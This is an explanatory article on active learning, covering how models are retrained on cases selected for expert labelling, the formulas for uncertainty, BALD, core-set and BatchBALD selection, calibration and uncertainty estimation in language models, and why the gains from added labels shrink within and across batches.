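# Choosing which cases experts relabel when a model is retrained in rounds, and why the gains shrink

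## How a model is retrained on selected cases

Active learning is a way of training a machine-learning model in which a selection rule, usually based on the current model, determines which cases annotators label next. A label is the answer for a case, such as "spam" for an email or "malignant" for a scan. Many models need hundreds or thousands of labelled cases before they perform well. The cases often cost almost nothing to collect, but labelling them can be very expensive. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording lasts, or nearly seven hours for one minute of speech. Marking genes and diseases in biomedical text usually requires biologists with doctorates. When labels are this expensive, a team cannot label every case and has to choose which ones to give the experts.

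The pool is the set of cases from which the team chooses. An annotator is a person or a model that supplies labels. *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025) and many other papers use "oracle" instead, which wrongly suggests that annotators never make mistakes. An expert is an annotator with domain knowledge, and experts make mistakes too. The annotation budget is the total number of labels, or hours of annotator time, available to the team. Counting labels is simpler than counting hours, but it treats a ten-second judgement and a ten-minute one as equal.

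### The loop

The work proceeds in rounds. A round is one cycle of selecting cases, labelling them and retraining the model, and the group of cases that goes to annotators in one round is a batch. The usual order is this:

1. Annotators label a small starting set, typically a random draw from the pool, and the team trains a first model on it.
2. The team runs the current model on every case left in the pool, and the selection rule turns each output into a score.
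3. The rule picks a batch, in the simplest version the cases with the highest scores.
4. Annotators label the batch. Those cases leave the pool and join the training set.
5. The team trains a new model on all the labels gathered so far.
6. The team measures the new model on test cases that it keeps out of training.
7. Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget is gone or the model is good enough.

The most common rule in step 2 is uncertainty sampling, which selects the cases where the current model's predictions are least certain. With two classes, these are the cases with predicted probabilities closest to 0.5. For example, an email with a predicted 52% chance of being spam goes to an annotator, while one at 99% stays in the pool.

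Once the team has chosen a batch size, the budget determines the number of rounds. *No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025), a comparison of selection rules for classifiers, gives the total number of labels as the starting set plus the number of rounds times the batch size. A starting set of 100 cases followed by 20 rounds of 45 therefore uses 1,000 labels. A batch of one is best in principle, because the team then uses the latest model to choose every case. However, MIT's lecture notes *Growing or Compressing Datasets* point out that retraining a large model after each label takes too much computing. Several annotators working in parallel would also have to wait for one another.

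### Early experiments and a current system

The method took shape in the early 1990s. In 1992 Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by committee*, proposed training several models on the same labels and then requesting a label for the case that splits their votes most evenly. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, replaced the committee with a single classifier and introduced the name uncertainty sampling. They tested it on recognising ten rare topics in a pool of 319,463 newswire headlines, where each topic covered less than half a percent of the headlines. For each topic they started from three positive examples and ran 249 rounds with a batch of four, for 999 labels in all. The program looked up the labels from categories derived from the news agency's keywords, so no one labelled anything during the experiment. In some cases random sampling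 needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same performance. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage of uncertainty sampling, because for six of the ten topics the 999 selected headlines produced a better classifier than the entire training set did, which Lewis and Gale took as a sign that their training procedure made poor use of large samples. By January 2009, when Settles issued the first edition of the survey, there were many selection rules and applications.

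*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google's advertising business used the loop to train language models to recognise ads with unsafe content, with clickbait as the example. In place of the starting set, the team gave a general-purpose model a written description of clickbait and had it provisionally sort the ads into clickbait and benign. They then grouped similar ads within each class, looked for places where a clickbait group overlapped a benign one, and gave experts pairs of neighbouring ads with opposite labels to judge. A random part of the experts' labels was used for further training and the rest to measure the model. The team planned to stop once the model agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with one another, or once it stopped improving. Every model stopped improving before it reached that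 level of agreement, and the team ended the work after six rounds on the easier of two tasks and five on the harder one.

### Measuring the result

A selection rule is usually compared with a random baseline, in which experts label the same number of cases drawn at random. *Op-Fed* (2025), a project that labelled opinions in transcripts of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee, defines the comparison exactly. The same class of model is trained on each of two labelled sets of equal size, and both models are tested on the same held-out cases. The better set is the one whose model scores higher.

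A learning curve plots performance against the number of labels used. A rule for choosing cases is worth using if its curve lies above the curve for random selection over most of its length. Settles gives an example with 2,000 online posts, half about baseball and half about hockey. After 30 labels, a classifier trained by uncertainty sampling was right on 81% of posts, compared with 73% for one trained on randomly chosen posts. Uncertainty sampling stayed ahead up to 100 labels, where the plot ends.

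A model's score on selected test cases does not estimate its performance on ordinary cases, because selected cases are unlike the pool by design. Lewis and Gale had already raised this problem. Krause and Chang tested their models on ads from the same selection as the training ads, so their scores measure agreement on confusable ads. The same models might do better or worse on everyday traffic.

Test labels can also be wrong. Label noise is the share of labels that are wrong, or the errors themselves. Annotators grow tired or distracted, and some cases are hard for anyone. Where even experts dispute the right answer, as they do over many ads, teams often measure agreement instead of accuracy. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, the agreement between two annotators beyond chance:

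κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means full agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means systematic disagreement. Correcting for chance matters most when one class is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of ads as clickbait. If they chose those ads at random, they would still agree on 90.5% of all ads, because both would label most ads "benign". If they agree on 95%, kappa is only 0.47. In the Google project, pairs of experts reached 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. Agreement between paid crowd workers and the experts was lower, at 0.59 and 0.41.

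### When the case is a pair of answers

The loop also applies to training chatbots, where a label often records which of two model answers is better. The label may come from a person, another AI model or an automatic check. Pairs of answers labeled this way are called preference data. Developers train a reward model on these data to score answers, then use the scores to train the chatbot.

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns two scores into a probability:

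P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Only the difference between the scores matters. If the scores are equal, each answer is equally likely to win, and if one answer leads by 2 points, it wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores so that the answers annotators preferred score higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this makes a reward model a proxy built from comparisons, and that its raw score is not an absolute measure of quality. The book recommends testing, among other things, how often the model picks the preferred answer in pairs it has not seen.

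The cases selected here are pairs of answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several rules for selecting them, including random choice. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the idea that pairs with nearly equal scores are the most informative. But a single label is least reliable on these pairs, because under the Bradley–Terry formula it is nearly random. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns that labels on very similar answers may be noisy and expensive.

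### New cases, old cases and who picks them

When labels are unreliable, a team can relabel, which means getting another label for a case that already has one. Relabelling uses the same budget as labelling new cases. For example, 900 labels can cover 900 cases once, or 300 cases three times with a majority vote on each. Labelling more cases gives a larger and more varied training set, while relabelling gives a cleaner one. Classic active learning leaves out this choice because it assumes one annotator and one label per case. In *Re-Active Learning*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) combined both options into a single problem, where the selection rule must choose between another label for an old case and a first label for a new one. They found that standard selection rules perform poorly on this problem.

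In the loop above, a rule chooses the cases and the experts only label them. Experts can also choose cases themselves, for instance by searching for examples of something rare. This is needed early on when a class is very small. If one text in 1,000 belongs to the class and annotators label 500 at random, there is a 61% chance that they find no examples, which would leave the model with nothing to learn the class from. Lewis and Gale avoided this by starting from known examples of the class, and suggested that in practice a person could instead supply a few words that suggest the class.

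### A threshold on a line

The standard illustration of what selection can achieve is a guessing game that Seung and colleagues called high-low. For example, 1,000 blood samples might be lined up by the concentration of some substance. A sample is healthy only if its concentration is below a certain level, which nobody knows. The boundary can lie in 1,001 places: before the first sample, after the last, or in one of the 999 gaps between neighbours.

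Labeling the middle sample cuts the number of possible places for the boundary from 1,001 to about 501. If that sample is healthy, for example, every sample below it is healthy too and needs no test. Each further label in the middle of the remaining range halves the number again, to 251, then 126, and so on, until only one place is left after ten labels. Uncertainty sampling works in roughly the same way, because a model that puts its boundary in the middle of the remaining range is least sure about the samples there.

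Random labelling is far slower, as the average number of places still open shows:

| Labels spent | Halving | Random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 126 | 400 |
| 5 | 32 | 285 |
| 7 | 8 | 222 |
| 10 | 1 | 166 |

Random labelling needs about 220 labels to narrow the boundary down to eight possible places, while halving needs seven. To find the exact gap, random labelling has to hit the samples on both sides of the boundary, which takes 667 labels on average. A random label helps only if it lands in the stretch where the boundary could still be, and this happens less often as the stretch gets shorter. On a continuous line, the share still open after P labels is 1/2^P with halving and on average 2/(P + 2) with random labels. Each halving gives one full bit of information about the boundary, while the information from each random label shrinks towards zero.

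Even so, each label rules out about half as many places as the one before, from 500 for the first to one for the tenth. A learning curve for this ideal case would rise steeply and then flatten.

The ten-label result depends on three assumptions. First, the labels contain no noise. One wrong label can send the search into the half without the boundary, where later labels can't help find it. Second, there is only one boundary, so labeling one sample settles the labels of all samples on one side of that sample. Third, the model class is correct, meaning that some setting of the model classifies every case correctly.

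Practical problems rarely meet all three. Langford's lecture slides, *Active Learning*, give an example with four groups along a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases. The best single boundary misclassifies 2.5% of them. Always labelling the case closest to the current boundary leads to a boundary with 5% errors, and more labels do not help because the labelled cases no longer represent the pool. Random labelling would eventually find the better boundary. When cases have more than one measurement, even clean labels and a correct model class do not guarantee that fewer labels will be needed. Settles cites a proof that, for models that separate classes with a straight line or plane, the number of labels can in the worst case grow as fast as with random sampling.

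### Where returns diminish

Diminishing returns means that each further label adds less than the one before, and it occurs in three ways. Within a batch, the cases with the highest scores are often similar, so their labels provide some of the same information. Across rounds, the model improves and the most useful cases leave the pool, so a batch of the same size tends to add less than the previous one. When experts label the same case repeatedly, each further label is less likely to overturn the answer that the earlier labels support.

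## Ways to measure how hard or unusual a case is

Most selection scores start from the model's class probabilities, which for one ad might be 60% benign, 30% clickbait and 10% scam. Other scores compare several models, estimate what retraining would achieve, or use only the case's position in the pool.

### Scores from one model

Uncertainty sampling has three common versions, and Settles' survey gives the formula for each:

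Least confidence = 1 − P(most likely class)

Margin = P(most likely class) − P(second most likely class)

Entropy = −Σ P(class) × log₂ P(class), summed over all classes

The rule picks the cases with the highest least-confidence score, the smallest margin or the highest entropy. The ad above has a least-confidence score of 0.40, a margin of 0.30 and an entropy of 1.30 bits. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely.

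With two classes, the three scores rank cases in the same order, because each depends only on how close the prediction is to 50%. With more classes, the rankings can differ. Least confidence uses only the top class's probability and margin uses only the top two, while entropy also rises when the remaining probability is spread over many unlikely classes. Experiments comparing the three have had mixed results. Settles considers entropy the natural choice if the team wants accurate probabilities, and the other two, especially margin, if it wants fewer misclassified cases.

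### Scores from several models

The committee method of Seung and colleagues needs models that differ from one another. A team can get them by training the same kind of model on different random subsets of the labels. The simplest measure of disagreement is vote entropy, the entropy of the models' votes. This treats a model at 51% like one at 99%. A second measure, the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the probabilities and measures how far each model is from the committee's average:

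Disagreement = average over models of Σ P_model(class) × log₂ [P_model(class) / P_average(class)]

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, reached the same quantity from another direction. They looked for the case whose label would reveal most about the model's parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In a Bayesian model, the labels so far leave a probability distribution over possible parameter settings, and the best next label is the one expected to shrink the entropy of that distribution most. Computing this directly would mean updating the distribution for every case and every possible label. Houlsby and colleagues used the fact that the expected reduction equals a difference between two entropies of predictions, which are much easier to compute:

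BALD = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

BALD (Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement) measures the mutual information between a model's prediction and its parameters. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022) equates this with the committee's KL score. Large neural networks have too many parameters for an exact calculation, so teams estimate it with a small committee or by running one network several times with random parts switched off (Monte Carlo dropout).

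BALD also works for preference data. Houlsby and colleagues treat a pair of items as one case with two classes, "first preferred" and "second preferred", so BALD can score pairs of answers for a reward model.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that BALD ignores which inputs the model will have to handle after training. BALD can therefore favour a case that reveals a lot about the model's parameters but does little to improve its predictions on those inputs.

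### Scores that use the rest of the pool

Expected error reduction, which Roy and McCallum proposed in 2001, addresses this problem. For each candidate case x, the program tries every possible label y, retrains the model with it, and adds up the uncertainty that remains over the pool:

Expected error = Σ over labels y of P(y for x) × Σ over pool cases u of [1 − P(most likely class of u after retraining)]

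The rule picks the case with the lowest total. With 10,000 cases in the pool and three classes, choosing a single case takes 30,000 retrainings, unless the team uses shortcuts such as scoring only a sample of the pool. The formula uses the model's own uncertainty as a stand-in for its errors, but *Estimating Optimal Active Learning via Model Retraining Improvement* (2015) notes that labelling an extreme outlier can make a model both more certain and more often wrong. Roy and McCallum's algorithms did not perform strongly in that paper's experiments.

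Distance and density need no predictions at all. They need a way to compare cases, usually a list of numbers for each case from a neural network that gives similar cases similar numbers:

Distance = distance from the case to the nearest labelled case

Density = average similarity of the case to all cases in the pool

Choosing by distance selects cases unlike any already labelled, including oddities that may never recur, while choosing by density selects typical cases. Settles describes a compromise that multiplies an uncertainty score by density, so an isolated case needs a higher uncertainty score to be chosen than a case with many close neighbours. None of these formulas prevents a batch from containing cases that are similar to each other.

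### Five ads compared

The table shows five invented ads and four models' predictions for each, as percentages for benign, clickbait and scam. The single-model scores use the average of the four predictions. Distance runs from 0 for a copy of a labelled ad to 1 for an ad unlike any labelled ad. The table omits expected error reduction because it depends on retraining and on the whole pool.

| Ad | Models 1 and 2 | Models 3 and 4 | Average | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy | BALD | Distance |
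|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50/50/0 | 50/50/0 | 50/50/0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| B | 98/2/0 | 2/98/0 | 50/50/0 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.5 |
| C | 60/16/24 | 44/32/24 | 52/24/24 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 1.48 | 0.03 | 0.3 |
| D | 70/30/0 | 40/60/0 | 55/45/0 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| E | 97/2/1 | 97/2/1 | 97/2/1 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.9 |

Entropy ranks ad C first, BALD ranks B first and distance ranks E first. A and B tie for first under both least confidence and margin, but least confidence ranks C next and margin ranks D next.

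Ads A and B need different treatment. Ad A looks ambiguous, meaning that competent annotators would disagree on it and more training does not settle it. Ad B looks like something the models have not yet learned, since each is sure of its answer and half of them must be wrong. Entropy is 1 bit for both ads because it uses only the average prediction, which is 50/50 in each case. BALD subtracts the uncertainty that each model has on its own, which is 1 bit for ad A and 0.14 bits for ad B, so the scores are 0 and 0.86 bits. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), a project that used BALD to choose which galaxy images to label, describes the condition for a high score as "confident disagreement between possible models".

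The distinction affects which cases take up the labeling budget. An entropy rule may keep sending the experts ads like A, because the models stay near 50/50 on similar ads after each new label. Houlsby and colleagues describe earlier demonstrations in which such rules repeatedly chose cases near the boundary or in regions with noisy labels.

BALD can separate the two only if the spread between the models reflects what they still have to learn. Models trained on the same labels can all miss the same clue. If all four had done so in ad A, they would still agree on 50/50, and BALD would be zero even though an expert could settle the case at once. BALD can also be too high. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) describes a committee in which each model is certain of a different class, while the classes are in fact equally likely. Mutual information is then as high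 as it can be, even though the committee's average prediction is exactly right. Ad B could be such a case if each model had memorised a different annotator's opinion on similar ads.

### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these scores except distance and density take the model's probabilities at face value. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with 80% confidence are correct. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, state the condition for every confidence level q:

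P(prediction is correct, given confidence q) = q

Calibration is different from ranking, which is the ability to give correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. A rule that selects the cases at the top of a list needs only good ranking. If a two-class model is overconfident to the same degree everywhere, uncertainty sampling picks the same cases as it would if the model were calibrated, because their order doesn't change.

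Uneven overconfidence does more damage. Suppose the model assigns 97% confidence to its labels for ads in a dialect that is rare in its training data, but only 60% of those labels are correct. Those ads, which could include Ad E, will have low uncertainty scores and will probably never reach an expert.

BALD is sensitive even to uniform overconfidence. Suppose training exaggerates all predictions by cubing the odds, so that 70% becomes 93% and 60% becomes 77%. The score of ad D then rises from 0.07 to 0.41, although the models have the same information as before.

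A well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful for selecting cases. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated prediction tasks in which the true probability of every outcome is known. In one task, 21.1% of companies default on their debts. A model that gave every company that same probability of default would be perfectly calibrated but could not rank the companies.

Calibration is also hard to measure. Most real cases have only one label, which isn't enough to tell whether a prediction of 70% should have been 60%. Analysts therefore group cases with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct predictions. Dai and colleagues tested a stricter version, which looks for the worst mismatch in any of about 50 subgroups. They applied it to the true probabilities, which have no calibration error by definition, and still measured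 an error above zero at every sample size they tried. A small calibration error on a few hundred test cases may then be due to chance alone.

### Four kinds of hard case

People use "hard" for at least four kinds of case, and the scores respond to them differently.

| Kind of case | Least confidence, margin, entropy | BALD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the boundary | High | High while the models disagree about where the boundary lies | Often low |
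| Ambiguous | High | Low in principle | No clear link |
| Rare but valid | High or low | High only if the models differ | High |
| Mislabelled | No direct signal | No direct signal | No direct signal |

A case close to the boundary has a right answer, and labeling it helps the model place the boundary more exactly. Ad D may be an example.

An ambiguous case has no agreed answer, so another label only adds another opinion. But ambiguity can depend on how much information the annotator and the model receive. One task from Dai and colleagues asks whether an AI system hid a secret letter in a file name. If the description reveals the letter, even the best possible predictor is wrong 1.9% of the time. If the description only narrows the letter down to a range of four, the error rate rises to 7.4%, and to 14.5% for a range of eight. Experts who disagree about an ad might likewise agree once they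 can see the page it links to. Collecting more labels of the same description would not resolve this kind of ambiguity.

An atypical case is one unlike most of the pool. Some atypical cases are rare but valid, while others are corrupted files or other junk, and distance measures find both. Uncertainty scores may miss the rare but valid ones, since a model can be confident about a case unlike any in its training data.

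The scores in this section cannot detect a wrong label, because they don't depend on the case's own label. Finding a wrong label requires comparing it with the model's prediction. Wrong labels can still distort the scores of similar cases through training. For example, one mislabelled ad may pull the model's predictions for similar ads towards 50/50, making those ads look ambiguous.

### Why rare cases can matter

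It may seem safe to ignore rare cases, since each of them affects so few predictions. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman argued against this in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), a theoretical paper that set out to explain why successful models fit almost every training label, including odd ones. The argument has three premises:

1. The data consist of many subgroups with a long-tailed distribution: a few subgroups are common, and a great many are rare but together make up a substantial share of all cases.
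2. Many of the rare subgroups appear only once in the training set.
3. The other subgroups do not reveal the right label for a rare one, and nobody knows in advance which rare subgroups will appear again.

Under these conditions, a model that does not fit a once-seen case will usually also be wrong about later cases from the same subgroup. In the simplest version of Feldman's model, the expected error is at least

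best achievable error + τ × expected number of once-seen training cases the model gets wrong

where τ is the expected share of future cases that come from a subgroup seen once in training. With long-tailed data and n training cases, τ is on the order of 1/n. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 training cases are the only examples of their subgroups, and that τ is 1 in 20,000. Those subgroups then supply 10% of future cases. A two-class model that learns only broad patterns and guesses on these cases gets half of them wrong, which adds 5 percentage points to its error. No single rare case matters much, but together they do.

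If the tail is thin, τ is far smaller and fitting cases seen only once has almost no benefit. The third premise may also be too strong for models that have already learned a lot in earlier training, because they can often infer the answer for a new subgroup from related ones.

Feldman's argument gives an average value for cases seen only once, but no way to tell the rare cases from the labeling errors. Feldman concluded that a learner that cannot tell them apart has to fit the wrong labels too. A team with experts can do better by asking one to check. The argument also covers only fitting labels the team already has, so experiments are needed to find out whether a budget is better spent on hard cases than on a random sample.

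### Predicting the errors of language models

Language models often answer in free text, where there is no fixed list of classes. Researchers have developed three main kinds of replacement score.

Token probabilities are the cheapest. A token is a word or part of a word, and the model assigns a probability to each one it writes. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) turns them into a single score:

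Uncertainty = 1 − exp(average log-probability of the answer's tokens)

This score cannot separate doubt about the answer from doubt about the wording. The second method, stated confidence, asks the model for a number such as "82%" or interprets words such as "probably". The third, repeated sampling, puts the same question to the model several times and measures how much the answers vary. Its best-known form, semantic entropy, groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" count as one, and computes the entropy over the groups. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that this usually takes about ten full answers per question, plus comparisons between pairs of answers. For a pool of 100,000 cases, that is about a million answers in every round.

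The usual test of an uncertainty measure is whether it gives wrong answers higher uncertainty than correct ones. AUROC is the probability that this holds for one wrong and one correct answer drawn at random, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only the model's text output, on four models and four question-answering settings. No method was best everywhere, but methods that compare several candidate answers were generally effective, and combinations of different signals did well under most conditions. They warn that a model's stated confidence may reflect a learned style of speaking more than the model's knowledge.

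Sampling-based scores have done well on images and audio. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 models that handle both images and text. On long open-ended answers, sampling-based scores had the best AUROC, and the models' stated confidence was close to chance. Semantic entropy with ten samples took 11 times as much compute as a single answer. For models that process audio, *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) found that semantic entropy generally beat token-level scores on understanding and reasoning tasks, but the ranking was less stable on tests of trustworthiness.

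Uncertainty scores work less well on ambiguous questions. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) tested six scores on five language models. It measured how much accuracy improves when a system withholds its most uncertain answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than withholding at random and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for four of the scores on Qwen3-14B. Most TriviaQA questions are clear, while more than half of AmbigQA questions are ambiguous.

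| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the most likely answer | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| CoCoA, which combines answer probability with similarity between samples | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Mutual information, estimated by repeated prompting | 0.20 | 0.01 |

AmbigQA may be harder in general, which could explain part of the drop. But the same pattern appears when questions are sorted by ambiguity, with error rates rising with uncertainty on clear questions and changing much less on ambiguous ones. The question "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" shows why, because both 256 and 21 are acceptable answers, depending on what counts as a level, and so the model's sampled answers vary. A predictor based on semantic entropy estimated a 74% chance of error for a correct answer.

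Staliūnaitė and colleagues then trained a second model to predict whether a question is ambiguous, and used its output to adjust the error prediction. This raised the result for semantic entropy to 0.51 on AmbigQA and 0.76 on TriviaQA. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the team chose its settings using the same questions it used for the final results. Ambiguity was hard to predict, with an AUROC of 0.73 on AmbigQA and 0.62 on TriviaQA.

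Tomov and colleagues used a committee of three language models, which is closer to BALD. They measured how well each score ranks questions by the gap between the model's answers and the true distribution of answers, again with 0.5 as chance. Mutual information scored 0.85–0.87 on TriviaQA but only about 0.5 and 0.6 on two sets of questions with several correct answers. Semantic entropy also fell, from 0.73–0.91 to 0.52–0.67. They estimated the "true" distributions from how often facts appear together in Wikipedia, which is a debatable standard. By this standard, a model asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen* should say Elsa 67% of the time and Anna 33%. A model that always says Elsa would count as poorly informed, even though its answer is always correct. Still, the fall is large enough to cast doubt on whether mutual information can separate ambiguity from ignorance in language models.

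The variety of a model's answers reflects gaps in its knowledge as well as ambiguity in the question, so *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes measuring ambiguity by estimating how many ways the question can be read. A team could use this estimate to set ambiguous cases aside before paying experts to label them.

More labels do not always improve the scores either. Dai and colleagues used KL divergence, where lower is better, to compare predictions with the true probabilities in a simulated peer-review task. Adding 50 labelled examples to a prompt that had none lowered the divergence from 0.248 to 0.203 for Jev, a model built to make decisions, but raised it from 0.199 to 0.411 for the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Luna.

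Confident errors are a problem for every score based on uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero, so a rule that selects uncertain cases would leave that case in the pool. The team would discover the error only if the case reached an expert another way, such as through a random sample.

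## Choosing a batch instead of one case at a time

The scores above rate each case on its own, but teams usually buy labels in batches, mainly because a large network can take days or weeks to retrain. Citovsky, De Salvo and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Active Learning at Scale*, add that annotators need training too, which is worthwhile only if many cases are ready for them to label. Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, give the example of a hospital that calls in a specialist to label one MRI scan, waits for the model to retrain, then calls in another for the next. One label also has very little effect on a large network.

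The simplest way to fill a batch of ten is to take the ten highest-scoring cases. This often works badly, because near-duplicates get nearly the same score and teach the model nearly the same thing.

Kirsch and colleagues showed this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They put every image in the pool three times, with slight random noise, and selected batches of ten images by BALD score. The resulting model was worse than one trained on randomly chosen images, and adding more copies made it worse still. BALD also did no better than random selection on a harder set of letters and digits, with no added copies and batches of only five.

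Even with better scores, choosing the highest-scoring cases can produce a poor batch. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) tested a rule that favoured the images on which the model did worst, using true labels that would not normally be available. In large batches, even this rule did worse than random selection. They attributed the result to similarity among the selected images, which left much of the pool unrepresented.

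### Diminishing returns within a batch

The remedy is to score the batch as a whole. Let f(A) be the value of labelling a set of cases A, for example the information that their labels give about the model's parameters. The function f is submodular if, for every set A that lies within a larger set B and every case x outside B,

f(A + x) − f(A) ≥ f(B + x) − f(B)

The left side is what x adds to the smaller set, and the right side is what x adds to the larger one. This is the exact definition of diminishing returns within a batch.

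Suppose four models classify three new ads, G, H and J, and each model is certain of its answers. G and H are the same ad in two colours. Models 1 and 2 label both clickbait, while models 3 and 4 label both benign. Only model 1 labels J clickbait. An expert's label rules out the models that disagree with it, so the value of a batch is the entropy of the models' combined answers. On its own, G is worth 1 bit, H is worth 1 bit and J is worth 0.81 bits.

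| Batch | Sum of the single scores | Value of the batch |
|---|---|---|
| G and H | 2.00 bits | 1.00 bit |
| G and J | 1.81 bits | 1.50 bits |
| H and J | 1.81 bits | 1.50 bits |

G and H have the two highest scores, but they make the worst pair. Once the expert has labelled G, the label of H adds nothing. J still adds 0.5 bits, less than the 0.81 it would add to an empty batch.

A pool of 10,000 cases contains more than 10³³ batches of ten, which is too many to compare. A greedy algorithm instead adds the case with the largest gain, recalculates the gains of the remaining cases, and repeats until the batch is full. In the example, it picks G or H first and then J, and no other pair has a larger gain.

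Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher proved in 1978 that a greedy batch is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best batch of the same size. If the batch size is b, then at each pick at least one case from the best batch would close at least 1/b of the gap between the current batch's value and the best batch's value. The greedy algorithm picks a case that is at least as good, so after b picks at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the initial gap remains, which is always less than 1/e.

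The guarantee holds only if f is monotone (adding a case never lowers it) as well as submodular, and is zero for an empty batch. The number of cases must be the only limit on the batch, so the plain algorithm loses its guarantee if the limit is expert time and some cases take ten seconds while others take ten minutes. The program must also calculate f exactly. The guarantee applies to f, not to the accuracy of the retrained model. Accuracy may be neither monotone nor submodular, because a wrong label can lower it, and the first example of a rare class may have no effect until a few others are added.

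### Core-set selection

Sener and Savarese's method ignores the model's uncertainty and tries to leave no case far from a labelled one. It minimises the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any case in the pool to its nearest labelled or selected case:

1. The network turns every case into a list of numbers, taken from its final layers.
2. The program finds the case farthest from all labelled and selected cases.
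3. It adds that case to the batch, updates the distances and repeats step 2 until the batch is full.

This is the distance score from the previous section, recalculated after every pick, so a near-duplicate of a selected case drops to the bottom of the list. Greedy selection gives a radius at most twice the smallest possible one. The 63% guarantee does not apply because the radius is not submodular.

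The reason for minimising the radius is a bound on the model's average loss over the pool, which holds with probability at least 1 − γ:

Average loss ≤ radius × (λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

C is the number of classes, L the largest possible loss and n the size of the pool. λ₁ and λ₂ limit how fast the loss and the class probabilities can change with distance. The bound also assumes that the model makes no errors on its labelled cases. A new label tightens the bound only if it shrinks the radius.

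The computation is fast at moderate scale. To pick 5,000 images when 10,000 already had labels, the program took 104 seconds to compute the distances and two seconds to make the greedy selection. An optional optimiser took another four minutes to improve on the greedy result, and could leave up to 0.01% of the cases uncovered as outliers.

Core-set selection beat every other method in Sener and Savarese's tests on three image collections, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Citovsky and colleagues later found that it did no better than random selection on the same collections, and suggested that this might be because they used the greedy version. That explanation is doubtful, because the greedy version had also beaten the other methods in Sener and Savarese's tests. Gupta and Lopez (2026), in *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning*, trained a network from scratch on CIFAR-10 and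 reached 58.7% accuracy with core-set selection, compared with 69.4% with random selection.

The method fails when the distances between cases are not meaningful or when the farthest cases are mostly outliers. Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds* that it often did worse than random selection on complex data when the network lacked a convolutional design, which suits images. They concluded that such networks had not learned a meaningful representation of the cases.

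### BatchBALD

Kirsch and colleagues applied BALD to the labels of the whole batch at once:

BatchBALD = entropy of the joint prediction for the batch − sum over its cases of the average entropy of the individual predictions

The ad example above is a BatchBALD calculation in which the second term is zero, because every model is certain. For a batch of one, the formula reduces to BALD. The method has three steps:

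1. The program runs several versions of the network on the pool, usually by Monte Carlo dropout.
2. It selects the case with the highest BALD score.
3. For every remaining case, it calculates the joint score with the cases selected so far, adds the best one and repeats.

BatchBALD's score is submodular and monotone, so the 63% guarantee would hold if the program could calculate the scores exactly. But the joint prediction covers every combination of labels, and a batch of ten cases with ten possible labels each has 10 billion. Kirsch and colleagues calculated the scores exactly for about the first four picks and estimated the rest from 10,000 sampled combinations.

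BatchBALD needed a median of 200 labels to reach 95% accuracy on MNIST with batches of ten, compared with 250 for BALD. Its results were close to those from choosing one image at a time. On CINIC-10, a larger image collection, it reached 59% accuracy with 1,170 labels, compared with 1,330 for BALD.

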